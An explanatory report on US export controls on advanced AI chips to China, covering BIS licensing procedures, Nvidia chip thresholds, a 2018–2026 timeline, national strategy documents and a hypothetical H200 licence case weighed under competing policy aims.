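# Whether an overarching strategy shapes US chip export control decisions toward China

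## How the United States decides which chips China may buy

An export control is a rule against selling or sending an item abroad without the government's permission. The United States has long applied such rules to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. For a little over two years, almost every change made the rules stricter. In 2025 and early 2026, President Donald Trump's administration let China buy some chips that the government had earlier withheld, but it tightened the rules again in November 2026.

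Some officials and analysts see a single strategy behind this record, some see several in succession, and others think the government never settled on a strategy. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who makes these decisions, what powers they have, and what they did in what order.

### Chips, and the machines that make them

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for video games. Training or running an AI model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs are far better suited to this work than ordinary processors because they do a great many multiplications at once. It also reports that the computing power of chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, doubled every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers,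 a common format in AI. At that pace, a country that could buy no new chips for three years would end up with chips about a quarter as powerful as the best on sale.

The military concern is that the same computing power can serve many purposes, including military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes export control rules and decides on licences. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists the development of better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses BIS wants to prevent. Chips are also an input to most of modern industry, and China has aimed since 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip business by 2030, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. China's policy of "military-civil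 fusion", which puts commercial advances to military use, makes it even harder for American officials to treat a civilian buyer as purely civilian.

Controls on chips reduce the computing power available in China now, while controls on chipmaking equipment reduce the number of chips that Chinese factories can make in later years. American firms design the leading AI chips, but Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines, so the US government had to negotiate with both countries to align their rules with its own. American equipment makers also had substantial sales at stake. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct US equipment exports to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and were $4.2 billion in 2024, after two years of controls.

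A government could sell China finished chips but refuse to sell it the machines that make them without contradicting itself. Looser chip sales alone are therefore weak evidence that Washington has changed its mind about Chinese chipmaking.

### From the statute to a licence

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence act. In section 1752, Congress told the executive to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary to restrict exports that would significantly help another country's military and harm US security, or to advance foreign policy significantly. The section's more detailed aims include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American "qualitative military superiority" and strengthening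 the defence industrial base. Congress also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, which in turn requires American firms to be competitive in world markets.

Congress did not rank these aims, so officials can cite the section on military superiority to block a chip sale or the nearby passage on competitiveness to allow it.

BIS writes the rules that implement the statute, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The White House budget office reviews any rule that it considers significant. The 2018 Act lets BIS impose changes without prior notice, as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes, whereas most federal agencies must first publish a proposal and wait for comments. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and invites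 comments afterwards. It can act even faster by writing to individual companies, as it did in 2025 to tell makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China.

Once a rule is in force, an exporter applies to BIS for a licence to make a controlled sale. Defense, State and Energy can each review the application and recommend a decision. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report by Michael McCaul, its chairman at the time, describes how the departments settle disagreements. McCaul thought BIS was much too willing to approve sales to China. A disputed application goes to the Operating Committee, where civil servants from Commerce and the other three departments give their opinions and the chair, a career BIS official, nearly always decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries who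 decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet members led by the Commerce Secretary, and then to the President.

Few disputes go that far. In the 2017 fiscal year, the departments sent 336 applications to the Operating Committee. The chair decided 112 of them without agreement among the departments, and in 18 cases went against the majority. Departments appealed 17 decisions to the assistant secretaries. McCaul complained that the deadlines are too short for serious analysis of a complicated sale, and that the deciding official works for a department that also promotes exports. His figures predate the AI chip rules, and he was arguing for a reform that would weaken BIS, so the figures are better evidence of how the process works than of how it has handled Nvidia.

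The formal procedure brings in the President last, but in practice the White House has stepped in much earlier. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump himself announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and BIS changed its licensing policy the following January, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS stated in its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's own security staff, had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.) They did so although the Treasury is not among the departments that ordinarily review licence applications. The committee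 procedure shows little of any overall strategy, because the largest decisions have bypassed it.

Congress can also make a decision itself instead of leaving it to BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Lawmakers have also been pressing for a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced processors to prevent smuggling (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

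### Limits, lists and licensing policies

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it, and BIS has tools for each of these factors.

BIS controls chips mainly through a limit on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. The October 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia avoided the limit by selling chips with slower data exchange. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around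 the limit by combining many small chips. BIS also applies the measure to whole data centres. The November 2026 rule covers remote access, the use of chips abroad over a network, above a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A fixed limit becomes stricter as the best chips improve, because the chips Chinese buyers may purchase fall further behind the frontier even if BIS changes nothing.

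The Entity List names foreign companies and people that the government judges to be involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or that might become involved in them. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on the list. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides whom to add. On 23 November 2026, a week after filing the remote access rule, BIS filed a notice adding the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia. BIS said there was a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not allege that any diversion had taken place.

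Listing one company does not automatically restrict companies related to it. The Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, listed during Trump's first term, sold its phone business Honor to a state-backed group in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing American technology. In September 2025 BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" to extend the same controls to companies owned by listed firms, then suspended it within weeks.

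US rules also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes with American technology, software or equipment.

Besides deciding which exports need a licence, BIS announces how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each on its merits. BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial. Being on the Entity List has not always kept a company from American goods either. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both listed, between November 2020 and April 2021.

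An approval does not guarantee that chips arrive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites records from a House committee that show licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved and not shipped. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped, and gave no reason.

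### The ladder of Nvidia chips

Much of the dispute concerns a few Nvidia products, some of which exist only because of the rules. The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications for 16-bit computation. The B200 represents the Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Compared with the H20 | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 6.7 times | BIS required a licence from October 2022 |
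| H800 | about 15,800 | 6.7 times | Free of the limit until BIS rewrote it in October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 1 | Below the limit; BIS required a licence from April 2025, then granted licences |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 6.7 times | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 15 times | Licence required; Congress is considering a ban |

The H800 was an H100 with the same computing power but a slower connection to other chips. Nvidia cut the data-exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, which kept the chip legal to sell to China for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. For the H20, Nvidia had to cut the computing power itself by about 85 per cent.

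A single score leaves out memory, and here that matters. The H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 does, which suits it to running finished models. The H200 matches the H100 in computing power but has more memory, and faster memory, so it is the better chip of the two. Even so, the step from the H20 to the H200 is the big one. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before a recent change in the rules and 3.54 times after it. The first figure is 6.7 times the second, which is exactly the distance from the H20 to the H200. ("Uncontrolled" is a generous word for a chip that still needs a licence.)

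### The decisions, 2018 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service's timeline runs to September 2025, and BIS notices and press reports cover later events. The Service's table dates the new licence requirement for the H20 to May 2025, but Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates it to April, which fits the Nvidia filing that the Service itself cites.

- August 2018, tightening: Congress and the President enacted the Export Control Reform Act.
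- May 2019, tightening: BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.
- May 2020, tightening: BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology.
- December 2020, tightening: BIS published a list of military end users whose suppliers need licences.
- October 2022, tightening: BIS imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips and new ones on chipmaking equipment.
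- January 2023, tightening: BIS added Macau to those controls.
- October 2023, tightening: BIS redrew the performance limits and caught the H800.
- December 2024, tightening: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and listed 140 more companies.
- January 2025, tightening: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which it never enforced.
- March 2025, tightening: BIS added 42 Chinese companies and organisations to the Entity List.
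- April 2025, tightening: BIS required a licence for the H20.
- May 2025, loosening: BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025, tightening: BIS required licences for chip design software and warned against using Huawei's AI chips.
- July 2025, loosening: BIS lifted the software requirement after China resumed licensing rare earth magnets.
- July and August 2025, loosening: the administration approved H20 sales, with 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the government.
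- September 2025, tightening: BIS withdrew standing permissions from Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China and listed 23 more Chinese entities.
- September 2025, tightening: BIS issued the Affiliates Rule.
- November 2025, loosening: BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- December 2025, loosening: Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026, loosening: BIS moved H200 applications to case-by-case review.
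- 9 November 2026, loosening: BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
- 16 November 2026, tightening: BIS filed the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November.
- 23 November 2026, tightening: BIS filed the Entity List notice on Megaspeed and six other firms.
- 3 December 2026, tightening if enacted: the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put the three chip bills into the defence act.

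## How governments set strategies against long-term threats

Congress did not rank the aims of export control, so an official reviewing an application to sell chips to China needs some other basis for choosing between them. Governments try to settle such questions in advance by adopting a strategy. Whether the United States has ever adopted a strategy for chips depends partly on what counts as one.

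### Four tests

An overarching strategy is a statement or understanding, shared across the government, that names a threat, sets a goal, ranks conflicting aims, and provides a way to judge whether the policy has worked.

If officials think the threat is Chinese weapons designed with the help of AI, they will mainly ask which customers get the chips. If they think the threat is China overtaking the United States in AI generally, every customer is a concern, including a retailer that uses the chips to recommend products. A goal specifies the outcome officials want, such as American data centres having ten times the computing power of Chinese ones. Officials also need a measure to track progress toward that goal. Without one, they can cite any outcome in favour of the controls, since a slowdown in Chinese AI would seem to vindicate them and rapid progress would seem to call for more.

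The ranking of goals matters most when officials must approve or refuse a chip export. Almost everyone in Washington would like China's army to have fewer chips, American firms to earn more and Beijing to keep exporting rare earths, but they disagree about which goal to give up when they cannot have all three.

Governments need the ranking more when a threat is long-term. When an army gathers on a border, the danger is plain enough to override most other concerns. A rival's progress in computing may take ten years to become dangerous, if it ever does, while the money from a chip sale arrives this quarter. Each sale is also a small part of the total. Without an agreed ranking, officials who weigh one sale at a time will each tend to find that the benefit is certain and the harm is slight and far off.

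A strategy document, such as the National Security Strategy, publicly sets out a government's aims. A government can publish one without having an overarching strategy, and senior officials can share an understanding that they never publish. Some scholars doubt that any large government can hold to a single plan for long. Trump's second administration nevertheless set itself a demanding standard in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which defines a strategy as a realistic plan that connects ends to means and says that a strategy must "evaluate, sort, and prioritize". It dismisses the strategies of earlier administrations since the Cold War as "laundry lists". The administration has therefore accepted the ranking test for itself.

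### How the United States writes its strategies

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which mainly reorganised the armed forces, requires the President to send Congress a national security strategy every year. According to *National Security Strategy*, by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the reports date back to 1987 and frequently arrive late or not at all. Under the U.S. Code, each report is due on the day the President submits the budget, and a new President must submit an extra one within 150 days of taking office. For Trump's second term, that deadline fell on 19 June 2025. The administration released its strategy on 4 December, five and a half months late, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

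According to the text reproduced by Justia, a legal publisher, Congress requires the report to cover the country's vital interests, goals and objectives around the world. The report must also describe the commitments and military capabilities needed to deter aggression, and the short-term and long-term uses of political, economic and military power. In addition, the President must assess whether American capabilities are adequate to carry out the strategy. Congress did not ask the President to rank the goals or to say what result would count as success, so a report can fully satisfy the law and still fail two of the four tests.

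The public may also not see the full strategy. The law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Annual national security strategy report*, requires the President to send the strategy in classified form and merely allows an unclassified summary. A secret ranking of aims for chip exports could exist, but it would be of limited use. Licensing officials, exporters and the allied governments whose cooperation the controls depend on would all have to act on it, and most of them could not read it.

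The National Security Council's staff usually compiles the strategy for the President to sign, according to the U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*. In a piece for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a former official who coordinated the work in 2009 advised later drafters to write a strategy that people can carry out, by deciding its purpose and goals, who will act, and how.

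The defence secretary then writes a more detailed strategy for the armed forces. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia, says the law requires this every four years. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defence secretaries have published such reviews since 1993 and have called them the National Defense Strategy since 2018.

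CSIS also points out that such a reference document is especially useful for an administration whose policies shifted at times during its first year.

Congress requires the defence secretary to write a strategy for long-term threats, which covers forces, allies and arms factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is outside the Pentagon and has to work from the President's more general strategy.

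### China and chips in four documents

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), from Trump's first term, called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and said China was seeking to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. It described decades of American support for China's rise as a failed attempt to liberalise the country. The administration also wanted to preserve the American lead in research, and listed advanced computing and artificial intelligence among the technologies to prioritise.

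Its chapter on protecting that lead was mostly about theft. The administration said competitors such as China stole intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It added that rivals used legal deals to reach experts and "trusted foundries", factories that make chips for other firms. It proposed closer screening of foreign investment, counter-intelligence and tighter visa procedures. The chapter does not mention export controls, which became the main instrument five years later. The administration also did not rank its four vital interests, which were protecting the homeland, prosperity, military strength and American influence, so an official could have cited prosperity to approve a chip sale or military strength to block it.

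The Biden White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) came out in the same month as the first controls on AI chips. It identified China as the only rival that both wanted to remake the international order and was gaining the means to do so, and it aimed to maintain "an enduring competitive edge" over China. Chips now had a definite place in the strategy, which cited a law authorising $280 billion for civilian research, especially in fields such as semiconductors, and promised to modernise export controls so that strategic competitors could not exploit American and allied technology.

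That is much closer to an overarching strategy, but it does not fully rank the administration's aims or define how to measure success. The administration put China ahead of Russia as a long-term challenge, but it also insisted that climate change, pandemics and other shared problems were not secondary to geopolitics, and it wanted China's cooperation on them. It said that it would not make concessions on other matters in return for that cooperation, which settles one conflict between its aims. It did not say how much American revenue an edge in computing was worth. It also did not say how large the edge should be, so a lead of six months or six years would qualify, although the two call for quite different limits on chips.

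The White House's 2025 strategy changed the tone. Its chapter on Asia is titled "Win the Economic Future, Prevent Military Confrontation", and a section on trade with China calls economics "the ultimate stakes". The administration listed harmful practices that had to end, including state-directed subsidies, industrial espionage and threats to the supply of rare earths, but attributed them to "any country or source". It wanted a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", alongside military deterrence and a commitment to stop any single competitor from dominating the region. Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in its *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that the administration had backed away from treating China as a strategic competitor across the board.

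Several passages in the 2025 text are relevant to chips. One of its five core foreign policy interests is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The administration also wanted to preserve the American advantage in technology with both civilian and military uses, including AI. It offered better commercial terms to countries that align their export controls with American ones. Most directly, it wrote that trade with China should be balanced and "focused on non-sensitive factors".

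The last phrase does not work as a rule for chip sales because the administration did not say what is sensitive. Someone who thinks an H200 is sensitive will read the sentence as a ban, while someone who thinks only Nvidia's newest chips are sensitive will read it as permission. The interests in spreading American technology and preserving an advantage can also conflict when the customer is Chinese, and the text does not rank them.

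The administration hoped the American economy would grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. People can use those figures to check progress on the economic goal, but not on a technological lead. Talmadge (2025), in *Breaking down Trump’s 2025 National Security Strategy*, argued that the strategy document presents no coherent strategy for securing the country. That criticism is fair for chip exports, but it seems too strong for the document as a whole, which puts the Western Hemisphere ahead of other regions and economic strength at the centre of its China policy.

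The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) released its latest defence strategy in January 2026. The *2026 National Defense Strategy* describes China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century. It sets the limited goal of stopping China or anyone else from dominating the United States or its allies, and disclaims any wish to "strangle or humiliate" China. It ranks defending the homeland as the first mission and deterring China as the second. Its rough standard of success is that an attack along the island chain running past Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines would fail.

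Readers have disagreed about how much the Trump administration's National Defense Strategy changes. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* found notable differences in the language on China but the same emphasis on deterrence, and the United States Studies Centre saw considerable continuity despite the breaks. The strategy mentions AI as a technology for arms factories to adopt, but it does not mention chips or export controls.

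| Document | Threat | Goal | Ranking of aims | Measure of success | Guidance on AI chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2017 | Yes: China and Russia | Yes: keep the lead in research and technology | No | No | None in the chapter on protecting innovation |
| National Security Strategy, 2022 | Yes: China above all | Yes: an enduring edge | Partly: China before Russia | No | Stronger controls, with no limit given |
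| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Partly: harmful practices more than China itself | Yes: economic and technological preeminence | Partly: regions, but not the aims behind a chip sale | Partly: size of the economy | Trade in "non-sensitive" goods, undefined |
| National Defense Strategy, 2026 | Yes: China's military build-up | Yes: prevent domination | Yes, for military missions | Partly: an attack would fail | None |

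The scores involve some judgement, and a more generous reader might give the 2022 text a full pass on ranking, but no plausible scoring would fill the last column. An official could learn from all four documents that China and technology matter, but not how to decide an application to export H200s.

In its National Security Strategy of December 2022, Japan called China its greatest strategic challenge and made protecting important technologies part of national security. In July 2023 the government began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The rule applies to exports in general and does not name China, but China is not on the list of friendly destinations that get simpler procedures. American rules, by contrast, single out China even when the President's strategy describes it in milder terms. Like American officials, Japanese officials have to decide for themselves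 how much an equipment maker's sales should count against the risk.

### One application for 100,000 chips

In this hypothetical case, Nvidia applies for a licence to sell 100,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company, which rents out computing power to other businesses. The figures are published ones where possible and assumptions otherwise.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Private company, not on the Entity List, with thousands of customers | Assumed |
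| Delivery | All 100,000 chips during 2026 | Assumed |
| Processing performance | About 15,800 per chip | Nvidia's specifications |
| Computing power China could add in 2026 without H200s | At most 1.5 million H200s' worth | Derived from an estimate by Chris McGuire |
| Chinese chip sales lost to this order | None | Assumed, because Chinese production is limited |
| American purchases lost to this order | None | Assumed |
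| Price | $30,000 per chip | Assumed |

The fourth figure is based on an estimate by McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, that exports of three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026. The three million chips would therefore provide at least twice what China could add without them, which puts that amount at no more than the equivalent of 1.5 million H200s. An order for 100,000 chips would then increase China's additions by at least 6.7 per cent.

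McGuire opposes the sales, and he made the estimate before anyone knew what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. If they could supply twice as much as his figures imply, the increase would be 3.3 per cent. His figure of three million chips was also a possibility, based on China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and Nvidia has delivered far fewer. At $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026 would be about 80,000 chips, so the hypothetical order is slightly larger than one quarter's actual sales. The 879,000 chips that BIS had licensed by May are a better guide to what the policy could permit. If all of them were H200s, which is another assumption, they would raise China's additions by at least 59 per cent, and a million would raise them by at least 67 per cent.

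#### Denying military use

An official whose overriding aim is to keep the chips out of military hands cares much more about who will use them than about the total number. BIS set the limit in its remote access rule at about 760 H100s, or about 760 H200s. By that standard, less than 1 per cent of the order would be enough to worry about.

The company's own record is not enough to decide whether to grant the licence, because its customers do the computing. Horowitz cites research that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia chips, and a military laboratory could rent them through an ordinary-looking business. The official refuses the licence unless the company can show who its customers are and let someone verify this.

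One could reasonably object that refusing a large commercial order may deny the army very little, because if it needs only several hundred chips, it can probably get them through smugglers or from a data centre abroad. The official can reply that a legal supply is cheaper and more reliable than a smuggled one. But the aim of keeping chips from the army justifies inspections and customer checks at least as well as it justifies a refusal, and a smaller sale to one manufacturer whose data centre is open to inspection might be acceptable.

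#### Keeping the maximum lead

The maximum-lead aim is to keep American computing power and AI as far ahead of China's as possible. Under this aim, the official compares the computing power that each country adds. If the United States adds U, the ratio of American to Chinese additions is U/B before the sale and U/(B + 100,000) after it. With B at 1.5 million, the sale lowers the ratio by 6.25 per cent, whatever the size of U. The fall would be larger if B were smaller.

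The chips would go to a single buyer, who could use them together. In theory, 100,000 H200s can perform about 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Assuming the buyer achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That was the threshold at which Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. McGuire gives a similar reason for having withheld older chips: buyers can combine many of them into a data centre good enough for the most advanced models.

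The official refuses the sale even if the customer is a civilian and promises to keep the chips from the army, because the US lead over China shrinks no matter who uses them.

#### Keeping market share

Under the market-share aim, the government wants Chinese customers to keep buying American chips, so that they stay dependent and Chinese chipmakers earn less. The official considers revenue and what the buyer would do instead. At the assumed price, the order is worth $3 billion, and the government would take $750 million of that under the 25 per cent share that Trump announced. The official also expects Chinese programmers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei's later.

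This official grants the licence, although the numbers support the decision less well than one might expect. According to McGuire, the H200 is better than anything Huawei plans to make for at least two years, and Huawei can make only limited quantities of its own chips. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, the order takes no sales from it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third of the fellows, doubts that China would stay dependent, since Beijing buys American technology partly to learn how to replace it. The remaining reasons to grant the licence are the revenue and the hope that programmers will keep using American technology out of habit.

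The assumption about lost Chinese sales is the one most worth varying. If half of the order's computing power replaced chips that the company would have bought from Huawei, China's additions would rise by at least 3.3 per cent, and Huawei would lose sales equivalent to 50,000 H200s. An official who cares most about the lead would still refuse the order, because China would still gain computing power. An official who accepts the same figures but cares most about market share would approve it with more confidence than before. They would agree only if the order replaced Chinese chips completely, so that China gained no computing power.

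#### Preserving the trade truce

In late 2025, Washington and Beijing each agreed to hold back some tariffs and export controls. An official whose first concern is this truce asks how Beijing would respond if the US refused a chip export, and in particular whether it would restrict rare earths again. The official gives little weight to the computing power of 100,000 chips, but does consider the timing. A refusal shortly before 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends, could do more harm than the same refusal a year earlier.

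The official approves the licence on the uncertain assumption that Beijing wants the chips. Horowitz noted early reports that China might turn down the H200 as it had the H20. If Beijing does not want its companies to buy the chips, neither granting nor refusing a licence would affect its goodwill. There is no published estimate of the rare earths that would be lost by refusing, so this official has to rely on guesswork more than the others.

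#### Same file, different ranking

| Aim placed first | What the official measures | Main figure | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying military use | Who can use the chips | About 760 chips, under 1 per cent of the order, would be enough to worry about | Refused unless the customers can be checked |
| Maximum lead | American computing power relative to China's | Ratio of annual additions falls by at least 6.25 per cent | Refused |
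| Market share | Revenue and Chinese dependence | $3 billion in sales | Granted |
| Trade truce | Beijing's likely response | No published estimate | Granted if Beijing wants the chips |

Real officials care about all four, so their decisions can depend on the order in which they apply them. An official who puts military use first can refuse a sale without weighing the rest. One who starts with the truce can approve it, count the revenue as a further benefit and treat the military risk as a reason to attach customer checks to the licence. The White House's 2025 strategy can be quoted for either decision. Its passages on non-sensitive trade and on preserving an advantage in AI can support a refusal, while those on spreading American technology and on a mutually advantageous relationship with Beijing can support an approval.

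The ranking also determines how officials react to news. If Huawei doubled its production, 100,000 H200s would add proportionally less to China's supply, which would weaken the maximum-lead case for refusing them. The market-share case for selling them would strengthen, because Huawei would have more chips to sell and more customers that Nvidia could win over. If Huawei's production collapsed, an official trying to maximize the US lead would have more reason to refuse, while one protecting Nvidia's market share could wait.

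Case-by-case review also makes it hard to control the total quantity of chips sold. An official might approve this order because an increase of about 7 per cent seems small, then approve the next one for the same reason. On McGuire's figures, fifteen such orders would at least double the computing power that China could add in the year. Someone has to set a limit on the total before the first application arrives, and that requires a numerical goal.

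## The view that keeping the largest possible lead was the strategy

In the hypothetical case, the official who put the American lead first could refuse 100,000 H200s without asking who would use them. Some former officials and scholars hold that the Biden administration decided real cases in much the same way from September 2022 to January 2025. They say the White House aimed for the largest possible lead, put that aim above revenue from sales to China, and had BIS write a series of rules to serve it.

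### From a couple of generations to as far as possible

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first AI chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology conference that the purpose of export controls had to change. In the prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said the strategic environment no longer allowed this, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the technologies that others build on, including the best processors and memory. A CSIS columnist, in *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, found some of the speech familiar and some of it new.

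In October 2022, BIS put export controls on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had released two newer generations, Hopper and Blackwell, so a sliding scale would have allowed the A100's sale to China. BIS instead kept the controls in place for the rest of Biden's term. This is good evidence that the approach Sullivan described in his speech was actual policy.

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on the National Security Council staff, explained the change three years later in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that the idea of staying two generations ahead became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it. He thought China was now such a rival. By then he worked for Anthropic, an AI company that favours export controls, but he had said much the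 same in office. On 30 September 2022, in a conversation that the Brookings Institution published as *Global China* (2022), he said that the United States had to "extend absolute advantage". BIS had recently written to Nvidia to restrict its best chips. Chhabra called those letters consistent with the overall approach and hinted that a public rule would follow. BIS issued it a week later.

Chhabra also said that officials targeted technologies that China would need years and deep engineering experience to copy, and saw no point in restricting anything it could reproduce quickly or buy from another country. Chipmaking equipment fits these criteria well, since five American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the advanced machines.

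Sullivan's other formula, "small yard, high fence", means restricting only a few technologies, but strictly. *U.S. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan defends Biden's industrial policy*, a news report on WebJosh, traces it to his Brookings speech of April 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. The yard is the set of technologies to control, and the goal of keeping the largest possible lead determines how tightly to control them.

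In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Chris McGuire called the largest possible lead over China the "North Star" of the export control policy. McGuire worked under Chhabra's directorate before joining the Council. He said that in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he and his colleagues were betting on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that AI models improve steadily as developers train them with more computing power. If the pattern held, whoever had the most chips would have the best AI. McGuire was not certain it would hold, but he thought the controls were worth having either way.

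The team also considered managing AI jointly with China and keeping it from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire said they rejected this because they expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and thought shared control was much riskier than an American advantage. This is evidence for the view, because choosing between alternatives is a large part of strategy.

Sullivan's aim meets the four tests better than the National Security Strategy that Biden published a month later. It identifies a threat (a competitor set on overtaking American technology) and has a goal. It also provides the ranking that Biden's document lacks, since an official told to keep the largest possible lead has little room to approve a sale that narrows it, however profitable. It is weakest on measuring success, where it has the same gap as Biden's document, because an official could tell whether the lead was growing but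 not when it was large enough.

### How the rules follow from the aim

The official reasons for the first rule were mainly military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its citizens. BIS restricted the whole country and set a presumption of denial for most license applications, though these reasons seem to call for a rule against military buyers.

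BIS justified the controls by citing military-civil fusion. Many earlier controls applied only when an exporter knew that a sale would serve a forbidden purpose, which had become harder to tell. If officials cannot separate the army from its civilian suppliers, they can keep chips from the army only by keeping them from everyone in China. Denying military use then requires nearly the same rule as keeping the largest possible lead. In 2025, Chhabra said more frankly that weapons design was the easiest use to explain in 2022, but that it did not need enough chips for the controls to affect it much, and that much of the concern was about where language models were heading. Critics take such remarks as a sign that the official reasons kept shifting.

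Each later rule closed a route by which China could still get computing power. The October 2023 rule is best known for restricting the H800, but BIS also worried about chips reaching China through other countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore extended the licence requirement to many countries that were under American arms embargoes or that raised security or missile concerns. BIS would normally approve sales to the countries without an embargo, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in an embargoed country such as China. BIS now also cited AI itself as a reason for the controls, saying that China wanted advanced models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment.

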